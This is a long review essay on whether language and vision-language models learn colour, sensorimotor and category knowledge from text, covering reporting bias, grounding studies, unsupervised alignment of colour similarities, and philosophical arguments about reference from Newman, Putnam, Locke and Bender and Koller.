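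Learned categories often follow the text and not the world, because people leave out what their listeners already know. This habit, called reporting bias, follows from the philosopher Paul Grice's 1975 principle that speakers give as much information as the conversation requires and no more. Someone unpacking the shopping has no reason to call a banana yellow but may well mention that it is green. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* that "people murder" is more likely in text than "people breathe". A learner that took frequency in text for frequency in the world would rate murder as more common than breathing.

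### Green bananas

In Google's collection of digitised books, "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana". Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, tested whether language models repeat such distortions. They chose 521 common objects and asked people online to rate how often each one comes in the 11 basic colours of English. The resulting dataset, CoDa, gives every object a distribution over these colours. For carrots, orange makes up about 80 per cent of the distribution.

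People mention an object's colour less often when it is obvious. In Google Books, a colour word comes just before the object's name in 5.6 per cent of mentions of objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, and in 20.3 per cent of mentions of objects that can be any colour, such as shirts.

Fourteen text-only models from the GPT-2, RoBERTa and ALBERT families then filled the gap in sentences such as "Most bananas are …". The table shows how well their answers correlated with the human ratings and with the counts from books.

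| Objects | Match with people | Match with text |
|---|---|---|
| One typical colour | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Two to four typical colours | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| Any colour | 0.43 | 0.63 |

The models matched the text more closely than they matched people's judgements. Paik and colleagues conclude that reporting bias inherently limits what a model can learn from text alone.

The table supports the first of these claims better than the second. The models did only slightly worse on carrots than on shirts. If reporting bias caused most of the mismatch, the gap should have been much larger, because no shirt colour is too obvious to mention. The counts also matched the colours of carrots (0.42) nearly as well as those of shirts (0.44). Bananas seem to be an extreme case, and counts of neighbouring words are generally a poor guide to colour.

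Paik and colleagues also tested CLIP, a model that learns from pictures and their captions. They trained probes to predict objects' colours from each model's representations. The predictions from CLIP's representations correlated with human ratings at 0.64, compared with about 0.55 for the best text-only models.

### What larger models learned

A year later, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues repeated the test with much larger text-only models in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022). For objects with one typical colour, the most frequent colour word in books is correct 44 per cent of the time, and the small models had done no better. The largest version of GPT-3 was correct 82 per cent of the time, and Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, 81 per cent.

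The prompts for both models included five completed examples, which made a large difference. Over all the objects, PaLM's answers without examples correlated at 0.46 with human judgements and 0.66 with the text counts, so it followed the text even more closely than the small models had. With one example the two correlations were equal, and with five the correlation with human judgements was higher, at 0.66 against 0.60. The model's parameters were the same throughout, so it had evidently learned a good deal about objects' typical colours, but whether its answers reflected this depended on the prompt.

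A model can still be following text when it no longer follows counts of neighbouring words. The sentence "leave the bananas until they turn yellow" gives their usual colour without putting *yellow* before *banana*. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that large models may remember longer passages of this kind, or may have learned that *most* calls for the ordinary case. Either way, text contains more information about colour than adjacent words suggest. This undermines the claim of an inherent limit, at least for the typical colours of common objects.

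### Does the effect persist?

Reporting bias in its original form, where a model labels bananas green because writers do, mostly affects small models. Tests from 2025 and 2026 instead measure whether a model can override the colour it has learned for an object when other information contradicts it.

In *Faithful-Patchscopes* (2026), four text-only models from the Llama and Qwen families put their own internal representations into words. They sometimes gave a biased answer, naming a familiar colour for an object instead of the one in the original context. This happened more often when the training text strongly favoured one colour. Each standard deviation increase in that imbalance multiplied the odds of a biased answer by between 5.7 and 9.3. Frequency still predicted individual cases only weakly. Given one biased and one unbiased answer, it would identify the biased one about 60 per cent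 of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

Researchers can test this more directly with vision-language models by showing them an object in the wrong colour. In *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026), most of the openly available models identified the colours of such objects correctly only about 30 per cent of the time. The paper suggests that the models perceive the colours well enough, but that their expectations interfere or they attach a colour to the wrong object.

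*When to Call an Apple Red* (2026) measures how much of an object must be a given colour before a person or a model calls it that colour. The researchers used line drawings and coloured anything from none to all of an object's pixels. Some objects got their usual colour, some got a wrong one, and some shapes had no usual colour. They asked people and models what colour each object was, then compared the answers with the rule that each had stated. People kept to their rules, but the models' knowledge of an object's usual colour overrode theirs.

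The small models of 2021 gave too much weight to the exceptions that people write about. Newer models have almost the opposite bias and give too much weight to the ordinary case. This bias is harder to attribute to text, because a vision-language model is trained on photographs of red apples as well as sentences about them.

Colour may be an easy case. Kamath and colleagues leave it out of their study because a black shoe and a black horse are roughly the same colour, so a model can learn *black* from one and apply it to the other. Colour words are also common, and *black* appears in 3.2 per cent of the captions in one large collection of images. Words such as *left of* are used to describe position in only about 0.1 per cent of these captions, because few people bother to write that a cat is to the left of a dog. On questions about position, number, time and negation, openly available models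 scored an average of 54 percentage points below people. More data and larger models did not close the gap, but captions from people whom the researchers had told to mention such things helped.

### From seeing to moving

Colour is one of many properties that people know through their bodies. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini with people on about 4,442 words. The human ratings came from two existing collections. In the Glasgow norms, 829 people rated words on scales such as how pleasant, exciting or concrete they are. In the Lancaster norms, 3,500 people rated how much they experience each thing through six senses and through actions with five parts of the body. The models received the same instructions as the people.

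The researchers compared how closely each model's ratings agreed with people's ratings to how closely people agreed with one another. They did this for four models on 18 scales, making 72 comparisons. The table counts the comparisons in which they found no clear sign that the model's agreement with people was lower.

| Kind of scale | Model as close as another person |
|---|---|
| Neither sensory nor motor | 16 of 28 |
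| Sensory | 4 of 24 |
| Motor | 2 of 20 |

All six successes on the sensory and motor scales came from GPT-4. The researchers also compared similarity structures, where the decline was less regular. For OpenAI's models, the match with people was only about 0.02 lower on the sensory scales than on the non-sensory ones, but about 0.21 lower on the motor scales. For Google's models, it was more than 0.2 lower on both, with no significant difference between the two. A steady decline from non-sensory to sensory to motor scales is therefore a fair summary of the overall results, but it does not describe either company's models well.

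Xu, Peng and colleagues offer two explanations for the poor motor results. Knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body, or people may write less about movement. The second would be another case of reporting bias, since hardly anyone mentions that smelling a flower involves bending forward. The ratings can't distinguish between the two explanations.

These results also concern only which senses matter for a thing, and a model could know that without sharing people's categories of colour, taste or smell. The visual scale, for example, measures how much people experience a thing by sight, so a model could rate *tomato* correctly without knowing what colour tomatoes are.

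GPT-4 and Gemini learned from images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM learned from text alone. Xu, Peng and colleagues found that the newer models improved most on the scales most closely related to vision. The strength of a scale's relation to vision accounted for 70 per cent of the variation in improvement between the two OpenAI models and 26 per cent between the two Google models. But the models in each pair also differed in many other ways. GPT-3.5's ratings of taste were far from people's, while GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as they agree with each other. Pictures have no flavour, and people's ratings of taste are almost unrelated to their ratings of vision, so better training on text probably explains a good part of the improvement.

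Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, made a better-controlled comparison by testing vision-language models against the text-only models they were built on. They asked 1,400 multiple-choice questions about perception, such as whether burgundy is more purplish or more orangish than red and whether frying fish is louder than steaming it. Across four such pairs, the model with vision scored only 2.3 percentage points higher on average. The best model tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 69 per cent, and people scored 86. The 2.3-point difference makes the 70 per cent figure hard to take at face value, though it does not prove that seeing is of little use, because adding images to a finished text model may achieve less than training on both from the start.

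### Listing and rating

Abstract words such as *justice* don't refer to anything visible, but people still connect them with experience. Someone asked about *art* might think of a particular painting, a concert or a feeling of awe. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) gave 21 models two association tasks that psychologists had already given to people. The models listed four associated properties or situations for each of 293 abstract nouns in one task, and five for each of 236 words in the other.

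The researchers sorted the answers into types, which in the first task were perception and action, emotion and inner states, social life, and association with other words. They then correlated how often people and models gave each type of answer for each word. In a further experiment, the same models rated 751 nouns on 14 scales, including colour, taste, emotion and morality.

| Task | Best model's match with people | Match between groups of people |
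|---|---|---|
| Listing properties, 293 nouns | 0.37 | 0.97 |
| Listing properties, 236 words | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| Rating on 14 scales | 0.76 | 0.89 |

When listing, the models gave too many word associations and too few emotions. Larger models did no better, and the models resembled one another much more than they resembled people. The models came far closer to people when rating, and larger models did better. Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that the models encode how words relate to experience but do not use this information as people do when answering freely.

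The gap in listing is probably somewhat smaller than it appears in the table. The human figures compare one group's average with another's, but ten runs of one model are more like one person answering ten times than like ten people. A single person would also match the group less well than another group does. This is unlikely to account for a difference as large as that between 0.37 and 0.97. The comparison between tasks is also imperfect, because the rating and listing tasks used different sets of words.

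### Opposites and typical birds

Some distortions come from the distributional hypothesis itself. *Big* and *small* mean opposite things, but both occur before *house*, *dog* and *mistake*, so a model that learns from contexts may treat them as similar. Yang and colleagues tested this with 349 sets of sensory words, checking whether a model's representation of a word like *small* was closer to *little* than to *big*. GPT-2 scored 50 per cent, the same as guessing, and BERT, the best of the models, scored 72. In this respect the representations follow the text, since *big* and *small* share their contexts even though big and small dogs look different.

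A similar loss of detail occurs within categories. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) took 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as birds and furniture, from classic psychological studies, including two by Eleanor Rosch. They used a standard procedure to group the items by their embeddings in more than 40 models. In each model's best layer, the groups agreed with the human categories at about 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Old programs such as word2vec did nearly as well as large modern models, so simple co-occurrence statistics evidently capture much of the difference between birds and furniture.

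People consider some members of a category more typical than others. For example, they consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. Shani and colleagues measured how close each item's embedding was to that of its category name and correlated the result with human ratings of typicality. For most models the correlation was below 0.2. Reporting bias may contribute, because writers have more reason to say that a penguin is a bird than that a robin is.

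Shani and colleagues draw a larger conclusion, that models compress meaning more efficiently than people do and lose nuance as a result. They score a set of categories $C$ by adding the information it retains about the items $X$ to the spread of the items within each category:

$$\mathcal{L} = I(X;C) + \beta\,\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{c \in C}\sum_{i \in c}\lVert e_i - \bar e_c\rVert^2$$

Here $e_i$ is the embedding of item $i$, $\bar e_c$ is the average embedding in category $c$, and a lower score is better. The models' groups always scored better than the human categories, but this was almost guaranteed. The groups were made with k-means, which works by reducing the same spread that the formula measures, and the formula measures it in the model's own embeddings. When Zaslavsky and colleagues measured colour naming against human perception instead, people's categories were very efficient. The weak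 results on typicality are more informative, because they do not depend on the formula.

### Asking the same models differently

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, reached a much more favourable conclusion with some of the same kinds of model. They used Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, trained only to predict the next word. The model was given example definitions, each followed by the right word, and then had to supply the word for a new definition, such as *moon* for "Earth's natural satellite". After 24 examples it was right 89 per cent of the time. They took the model's internal representation at that point as its concept.

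These representations matched human judgements well. The similarities between them correlated at 0.78 with people's ratings of word similarity, compared with 0.46 for fastText's embeddings. They sorted objects into human categories with 91 per cent accuracy. They also predicted people's ratings on 52 scales, such as how fast animals are, with a median correlation of 0.82.

Most of the apparent conflict with Shani and colleagues comes from a difference in methods. Both studies found that models recover broad categories. To test finer distinctions, Shani and colleagues compared the embedding of a bare word with that of its category, while the other study gave Llama a full definition and dozens of examples. That is a more realistic test of what a model can do, but the definition also helps the model, because a person has already put the important facts into it. FastText had no such help, so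 part of Llama's lead over it comes from the definitions.

Chlapanis and colleagues' models, which had neither definitions nor scales when they listed properties, did worst. This order of results is roughly what one would expect if models learn many human distinctions from text but use them only when the task calls for them. Xu, Zhang and colleagues say that a model does not necessarily use these representations when it produces ordinary text. PaLM's answers about the colours of objects had changed in the same way once it was given examples.

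A model's ability to use a rating scale matters too. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on people's ratings of words. On English words, the match between its similarity structure and people's rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised the same figure to 0.58. Training on questions and answers helped much less, so the improvement depended on training the model on a task similar to the one used to test it.

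This training added information from people with bodies, so the improvement does not prove that the model already contained all the relevant information. But the Dutch ratings covered only the senses, and the match on actions still rose from 0.11 to 0.35. Either the model already contained unused information about actions, or it learned the connection from the sensory ratings.

Differences in task do not explain every gap between Llama and people. Even with definitions and examples, Llama differed from people most on colour, followed by texture and shape, much as blind people do worst on the colours of animals. In another test, the task was to pick the odd one out of three objects. Llama's representations gave the human answer 52 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing and a ceiling of about 68 per cent set by agreement among people. The people had looked at photographs,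 and Llama did worst when their choices depended on colour or texture. A photograph shows an object's colour, which a person writing a definition may not think worth mentioning.

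## Can relations alone fix what a category is about?

If a text-only model closed all of these gaps, its colour words would be related to one another exactly as colours are for people. Its *red* would then have the right place among its other categories, but it might still not be about red. Philosophers have argued about a general version of this problem since the 1920s.

### Newman's objection

Bertrand Russell claimed in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that our perceptions let us infer only the structure of the physical world. Landini, in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, describes this as the thesis that physics must confine itself to the world's structural features. Two sets have the same structure if we can pair off their members so that a relation holds between two members of one set exactly when a matching relation holds between their partners in the other. On Russell's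 view, we could learn from physics that the causes of our colour experiences are arranged like the experiences, but not what those causes are.

The mathematician Max Newman replied in 1928 that such knowledge amounts to almost nothing. He relied on a theorem, quoted in *Is Structure Not Enough* (Votsis 2003), that we can find relations with any structure we like among any collection of things, as long as the number of things is right.

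The proof is short. Suppose four colours form a ring, in which red is next to yellow, yellow to green, green to blue, and blue to red. Take a spoon, a cup, a brick and a shoe, and pair them with the four colours in that order. Then define a new relation that holds between the spoon and the cup, the cup and the brick, the brick and the shoe, and the shoe and the spoon. In logic a relation is only a set of pairs, so the spoon and the cup don't need to have anything in common. If $R$ is the original relation and $h$ pairs each colour with an object, the new relation $R'$ is

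$$R'(h(x), h(y)) \iff R(x, y)$$

The four objects now have the structure of the colour ring. If we know only that four things form a ring under some relation or other, we know only that there are four of them.

Russell wrote to Newman that April and, on the usual reading of his letter, conceded the point. (Landini thinks that a "not" is missing from the published text, which would change our picture of how Russell saw the challenge.)

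*Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* distinguishes two readings of Russell. On the first, we know only that some suitable relations exist, which tells us only how many things there are. On the second, we know a particular structure, and so a great deal about how things are related, but not which things they are. The second reading is closer to the problem of a model's *red*. Even if the model has learned a rich and accurate pattern, we would still have to ask which things in the world belong at each place in it.

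### Cats and cherries

Hilary Putnam reached a similar result by starting with words that already refer to things. A language might use *Tom* to name a tomato and *Lim* to name a lime, and apply *red* only to the tomato and *green* only to the lime. We can reinterpret all four words at once, so that *Tom* names the lime, *Lim* names the tomato, *red* applies to the lime and *green* to the tomato. "Tom is red" is still true, because *Tom* now names the lime and *red* now applies to it. Every other sentence in the language also keeps its truth value.

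The same works for any permutation $p$ of all the objects in the world. If a name referred to $x$, let it refer to $p(x)$, and if a word applied to $x$, let it apply to $p(x)$. Putnam, for example, reinterprets "a cat is on a mat" using cherries and trees, so that the sentence is true in exactly the same possible circumstances as before, although *cat* no longer means cat.

PhilPapers' *The Model-Theoretic Argument* explains that Putnam suggested *cat* might refer to cherries only because he wanted to reduce a rival view, metaphysical realism, to absurdity. On that view, even a theory that fits every observation and is ideal in all other respects could be false. Azzouni stresses that Putnam always began with "operational" constraints on interpretation, which come from observation, and "theoretical" ones, which usually consist of sentences that the interpretation must make true. Azzouni thinks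 the theoretical constraints can do little to fix reference by themselves.

A text-only model learns only from sentences. If Putnam's argument is sound, even a complete and true body of text would fit an interpretation in which *red* applies to limes, provided that the other words were reinterpreted to match.

David Lewis replied in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984) that some interpretations are better than others because of what the world is like. Cats form a natural class, with a great deal in common, whereas the things that Putnam's reinterpreted *cat* applies to do not. Lewis meant that the class must actually be natural, whether or not anyone says so. He was not adding the sentence "*cat* refers to a natural class" to the theory, since Putnam had already argued that a permutation could reinterpret such a sentence along with the rest. Lewis's solution therefore depends on a constraint from the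 world, namely real similarities between objects.

### When the relations are specified

Newman and Putnam get their results by allowing any relation to stand in for any other. If the relation must be a specific one, such as distance or degree of similarity, most mappings fail to preserve it.

Suppose we want to match the corners A, B and C of a triangle to the corners A′, B′ and C′ of a copy, using only the distances between corners. If all the sides are equal, A can go to any of three corners and B to either of the other two, which gives $3 \times 2 = 6$ equally good mappings. Now let AB be 2, BC be 3 and CA be 4. The table shows what happens to these distances under each mapping.

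| A, B and C go to | AB should be 2 | BC should be 3 | CA should be 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A′, B′, C′ | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| A′, C′, B′ | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| B′, A′, C′ | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| B′, C′, A′ | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| C′, A′, B′ | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| C′, B′, A′ | 3 | 2 | 4 |

Only the first mapping preserves all three distances. Because the distances are unequal, they identify each corner without labels. A spoon, a cup and a brick picked at random are also very unlikely to lie at distances in the ratio 2 to 3 to 4, so someone who claims that three things are spaced this way has told us more than how many things there are.

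This is a good answer to Newman's theorem, but Smithson (2017), in *Newman's Objection and the No Miracles Argument*, notes the common complaint that such replies "give up the spirit" of the view that we know only structure. To say that the relation is distance, and not some other relation with the same pattern, we have to know more than the pattern. Purely differential categories had the same problem, since words have to differ in some definite respect.

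If a third triangle also has sides of 2, 3 and 4, the first triangle matches it in exactly one way too. The distances determine which corner goes with which once we have chosen a triangle to compare, but they do not determine which triangle to choose.

### The inverted spectrum

John Locke wondered whether a violet might produce in one person the experience that a marigold produces in another. Both people would call violets violet and marigolds yellow, because both had learned the words from the same flowers. Nobody could discover the difference if swapping the colours left all the relations among them unchanged.

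In 1999 the psychologist Stephen Palmer examined which exchanges of this kind could escape detection, and found that asymmetries in colour space rule many of them out. An exchange of yellow and blue is easy to detect, because vivid yellows are lighter than vivid blues. In CIELAB, the purest yellow on a standard computer screen lies about 97 units from white, and the purest blue about 150. Someone who experienced yellow and blue the other way round, but black and white as usual, would judge yellow to be further from white than blue is. We could detect the exchange from the person's similarity ratings, even if they named every colour correctly.

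Exchanging black and white as well would make the inversion harder to notice, since dark blue would then take the place of light yellow. But the fit would still be imperfect, because that blue is about 138 units from black.

An exchange of red and green is probably the hardest to rule out in this way. Palmer pointed out another asymmetry, in colour categories. English has a separate basic term, *pink*, for light reds but none for light greens. This is weaker evidence than the difference in lightness, because almost all the languages in the World Color Survey lack a term for pink. If *pink* is largely a convention of English, speakers with inverted experiences could have learned it as easily as anyone else.

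Asymmetries can exclude an exchange of colours within the usual range, but not the person Palmer imagined, whose experiences come from an entirely different range and have the same similarities to one another as ordinary colour experiences. This person is like the third triangle. Palmer accepted that behaviour can reveal only how experiences are related, a limit he called the isomorphism constraint.

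### Matching 93 colours without their names

Researchers can now test how uneven colour similarities are by trying to match two sets of colours without using their labels. This method, called unsupervised alignment, takes two similarity structures, which are tables of how alike every pair of items is, and looks for the mapping between items that best preserves these similarities. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024) applied it to people and language models in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*.

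The researchers used ratings of how different pairs of colours looked, from 0 to 7, drawn from a set of 93 colours. They averaged the ratings that 426 people with typical colour vision had given. They then asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the pairs on the same scale, giving the colours as hex codes. As simple comparisons, they calculated the distances between colours in CIELAB and between the red, green and blue values encoded in the hex codes.

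The method looks for the table of weights $\Gamma$ that makes this sum as small as possible:

$$\sum_{i,j,k,l} (D_{ij} - D'_{kl})^2\, \Gamma_{ik}\,\Gamma_{jl}$$

$D_{ij}$ is the difference between colours $i$ and $j$ in one table, $D'_{kl}$ is the difference between colours $k$ and $l$ in the other, and $\Gamma_{ik}$ is large if the method matches $i$ with $k$. The sum is small when the method matches pairs of colours that are equally far apart in their tables. We did the same with the triangles, but 93 colours have about $10^{144}$ one-to-one mappings, far too many to check. The researchers therefore ran 500 searches from different starting points and kept the one with the lowest sum. They used the colours' labels only afterwards, to count correct matches.

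| Compared with people who have typical colour vision | Correlation | Correct matches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| CIELAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| Red, green and blue values | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| People with red–green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7.5% |

Guessing would match one colour in 93 to the right partner, or 1.08 per cent. GPT-4's ratings matched 85 colours correctly and CIELAB's matched four, though the two correlated with people's ratings almost equally well.

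An invented example shows how a high correlation can go with a complete failure to match.

| Pair | Difference for people | Difference for a model |
|---|---|---|
| *red* and *orange* | 1 | 2 |
| *blue* and *green* | 2 | 1 |
| *red* and *green* | 7 | 7 |
| *red* and *blue* | 8 | 8 |
| *orange* and *green* | 8 | 8 |
| *orange* and *blue* | 9 | 9 |

The two columns have a rank correlation of 0.94. Of the 24 possible mappings, only one preserves every difference perfectly, and it gets all four colours wrong: it matches people's red with the model's *green*, their orange with its *blue*, their green with its *red* and their blue with its *orange*. The correlation is high because both tables have the same broad groups, but the match depends on small differences that distinguish one group from the other.

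With 93 colours, there are many more differences to get right, so GPT-4's 91.4 per cent is unlikely to be due to chance. The result is also relevant to the inverted spectrum, because the similarities between colours are uneven enough to identify nearly all of them, at least when averaged over hundreds of people.

It is less clear what GPT-4 learned from text. Kawakita and colleagues say that its training may have included images, and it received the colours as codes. They argue that it was not simply calculating distances from the codes, because such distances hardly matched people's ratings. That conclusion may be premature, because the poor match could come from how the values are spread. People can't rate any difference above 7, so their ratings may bunch near the top of the range in a way that CIELAB distances do not. The researchers rescaled every table to run from 0 to 1, but this does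 not make the spreads alike. A rank correlation ignores the spread, but the alignment method compares the sizes of the differences between colours. GPT-4 used the same 0 to 7 scale as people, which could have given it an advantage that has little to do with colour. A fairer test would also give the CIELAB distances the same spread as the ratings.

GPT-3.5 used the same scale, but only 11 of its colours were matched correctly, so the scale can't fully explain the results. Most of its wrong matches were still with similar colours. The study examines the models' answers, and Kawakita and colleagues leave open whether GPT-4 represents colours internally as people do.

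### A few anchors

People don't have to match colour words to colours from relations alone, because as children they hear *red* while someone points at a tomato. A known pairing of a word with what it names is an anchor. If the learner already has the right relations, a few anchors may be enough to match the remaining words, just as someone lost in a forest who learns which way is north also knows which way is south.

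Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, use this comparison to explain their test of GPT-2 and GPT-3, which had learned only from text. They gave each model the names and red, green and blue values of some example colours, including the main colours and various shades of red. The model then had to name colours it had not been shown, such as navy blue.

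A model might have memorised such codes from the web, so Patel and Pavlick repeated the test after rotating the whole colour space by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Every name now went with the wrong code, but the distances between the colours stayed the same. In a third version they assigned the codes to the names at random, which destroyed the relations too. They ran similar tests with compass directions and with words like *left* and *up*, which they showed as the position of a 1 in a grid of zeros. The table shows how often GPT-3's top answer was right for new items.

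| Kind of word | True codes | Rotated | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 23% | 21% | 11% |
| Compass directions | 30% | 29% | 8% |
| *Left*, *up* and similar words | 28% | 27% | 13% |

GPT-3 did almost as well in the rotated worlds as in the true one, but clearly worse in the random one. All the GPT-2 models did much worse. *Representation in large language models* (2025) treats the colour result as evidence that GPT-3 was not using a look-up table, since no such table could contain the rotated pairs.

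One weakness of the colour test is that Patel and Pavlick counted an answer as right if it was part of the correct name, so *blue* was accepted for *navy blue*. A program that copied the name of the nearest example could therefore score in both the true and the rotated worlds without knowing anything about colour words. They report that requiring the exact name lowered the scores but left the pattern the same. Compass directions are better evidence, because a model that has seen only north and east has no example of *south* to copy.

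Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that domains such as direction have an intrinsic relational structure. *Left* is defined relative to *right*, and *east* relative to *west*, which makes these domains favourable cases for learning from relations. But we could not work out what *cherry* refers to from the meaning of *cat*.

The rotated worlds also show that the relations between colour words leave open which codes the words go with. GPT-3 adapted to a world in which *red* went with the wrong code as readily as to the true one. What it had learned about colour words helped it extend the examples, but the examples, which Patel and Pavlick supplied, determined which codes the words went with.

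### Pictures and sentences

A stronger test of relations is to match words with things a separate model has learned about from images. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) did this for ten classes, such as cats, dogs and aeroplanes, in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*. They took the average representation of each class in a vision model and of each class name in a language model. Then they looked among the $10! = 3{,}628{,}800$ possible mappings for the one that best preserved the distances between classes.

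Most combinations of models did better than the 10 per cent expected by chance. DINOv2, a vision model trained on images without captions, got 80 per cent of the classes right on one set of images and 100 per cent on another. High accuracy depended on finding the best-fitting mapping, however. In a comparison of search methods, one that always found it matched all ten classes correctly, while another that found somewhat worse fits got only 38 per cent right.

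Matching more classes is harder because the vision and language models have to agree on finer differences. For larger sets, Schnaus and colleagues used the correct pairing to choose the classes on which the two models agreed best. The good results for sets of up to about 40 classes therefore show that some sets of this size can be matched well, but not that someone without the pairing could find them. The researchers also note that symmetry can make a match ambiguous, as with the equilateral triangle, and that ideas such as freedom of speech may have no counterpart among images.

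Later work moved from classes to single images. In *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026) gave their method a set of photographs and a set of captions that did not belong to them. They then tested it on new photographs with known captions, measuring the share of captions it ranked above the right one. This share averaged 15 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and 0.06 per cent for a model trained on 400 million images with their captions. The method could roughly identify the kind of scene in a photograph but usually missed the details. It still did better than guessing when the photographs and captions came from different collections, though the share rose to 24 per cent.

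Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Pairwise to Collective*, found that matching one vision model with one language model failed in 68 of 105 attempts. When they first combined seven vision models into one space and three language models into another, none of the 105 attempts failed, and the share of captions ranked above the right one fell from about 15 per cent to 1. The combined spaces resembled each other more than the individual models did.

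This is impressive evidence that text and images share a good deal of structure, though they do so partly because people write captions to describe pictures. Schnaus and colleagues admit that much of the text on the web does not describe anything visible and may be harder to match.

The researchers also had to check the matches against pairs they already knew. Yin and colleagues warn that a mapping can fit very well by the method's own measure even when the matches are wrong, as in the example of the four colours. Schnaus and colleagues say that nobody can yet tell reliably from unpaired data whether two spaces are similar enough to match. Yin and colleagues suggest checking a mapping against those found with other pairs of models. In their tests, this check was good at spotting failures, but mappings that agree could still share a mistake.

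### Does a match amount to reference?

Even a perfect match would leave open whether the model's words refer to the things we have matched them with. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate, and these intentions are about things outside language. In their thought experiment, two English speakers live on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages and starts to answer in place of one of the speakers. It can manage small talk, but when the other speaker asks how to fight off a bear with sticks, it has no useful answer because it doesn't know what *bear* and *stick* refer to.

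The story makes both a prediction and a philosophical claim. The prediction now looks wrong, since language models give sensible advice about bears. Bender and Koller can reply that models were trained on far more text about bears than the octopus had seen, and that good advice does not show that a model's words refer to anything, because the octopus could get every answer right by luck and still know nothing about bears.

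Anders Søgaard answered in 2023 that the octopus could work out what the words refer to if the relations between them matched the relations between things. Unsupervised alignment shows how this could be done. *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?*, by Li, Kementchedjhieva, Søgaard and colleagues, compares four families of language models with three kinds of vision model and finds that the language models' representations partly converge on the structure of the vision models'. How closely they match depends partly on how common a word is and how many senses it has.

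The obvious objection is that the octopus needs two sets of relations before it can match them. It lives in the sea and could perhaps compare words with what it sees there, but a text-only model has only the words. In all the experiments above, researchers supplied the second set and searched for the match. Quigley and Maynard (2026), in *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims*, treat anything researchers add only for an evaluation as part of the measuring instrument, not the system. They add that agreement with an analyst's chosen interpretation does not settle whether that interpretation captures the system's own content.

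Søgaard could reply that the match exists whether or not anyone looks for it, but the match alone would still not fix what the words refer to. Suppose a model's colour words had exactly the same relations to one another as the 93 colours. There would be only one way to match the words to the colours, but the words would match Kawakita and colleagues' stored table of human ratings equally well. Nobody thinks that *red* refers to a row in a table, so something besides the match has to rule that out.

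In 2022, Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued that a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts, which they call its role, and that reference is not essential. *Unicorn*, for example, means something although there are no unicorns. On this view, which is the closest to Saussure's account of value, a language model that has learned the right roles has at least part of what people mean by words. A critic can answer that *red* is different, because someone who knows every relation between *red* and other words but can't say which of two shirts is red seems to have missed something about the word. Piantadosi and Hill can accept that such a person lacks something useful, and that contact with the world would make a concept richer. They deny only that meaning requires such contact. If so, their theory explains what a model's *red* means without addressing what it is about.

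Mollo and Millière think a model's history could make its internal states about things in the world. They draw on theories in which a state represents something if it carries information about that thing and has the function of doing so. A heart has the function of pumping blood because pumping is why hearts survived. Similarly, training might preserve a pattern in a model because the pattern tracked something real. They think this is most plausible when people's judgements of a model's answers help shape it, for example when people reward true answers about the world, though training on text alone might be enough in limited domains. But ordinary training rewards a model for predicting words. A pattern that tracked only what people write about red things would usually be just as successful, so its function might be only to predict text. Mollo and Millière's best reply is that a model sometimes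 predicts text well because it has learned how the thing described works, as when a model learns the positions on a game board from a list of moves.

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen look instead to the people who wrote the text. They rely on the view that a speaker's words can get their reference from the speaker's community. Many philosophers have held this view since the 1970s, partly because of an example that Putnam gave before he developed his permutation argument. Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, and he said that his ideas of the two were the same. Yet his *elm* referred to elms and his *beech* to beeches, because other people in his community could tell them apart. A model's words might get their reference in the same way. The word *red* in its training text goes back through many writers to people who saw red things, so the text is not a set of arbitrary marks.

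On this account, it hardly matters how well a model's colour words match CIELAB. Nothing Putnam knew about elms and beeches would have let anyone match the words *elm* and *beech* to the trees, but his words still referred to them. The open question is whether a model takes part in the community's use of words or only reproduces it. A parrot that says "red" also got the word from English speakers, so Mandelkern and Linzen need some way to distinguish the model from the parrot. People who borrow a word usually intend to use it as others do, but it is disputed whether a language model has such intentions. The most promising difference is that a model, unlike a parrot, combines the word with others as speakers do, but relying on this brings back some of the relations between words that their account seemed able to do without.

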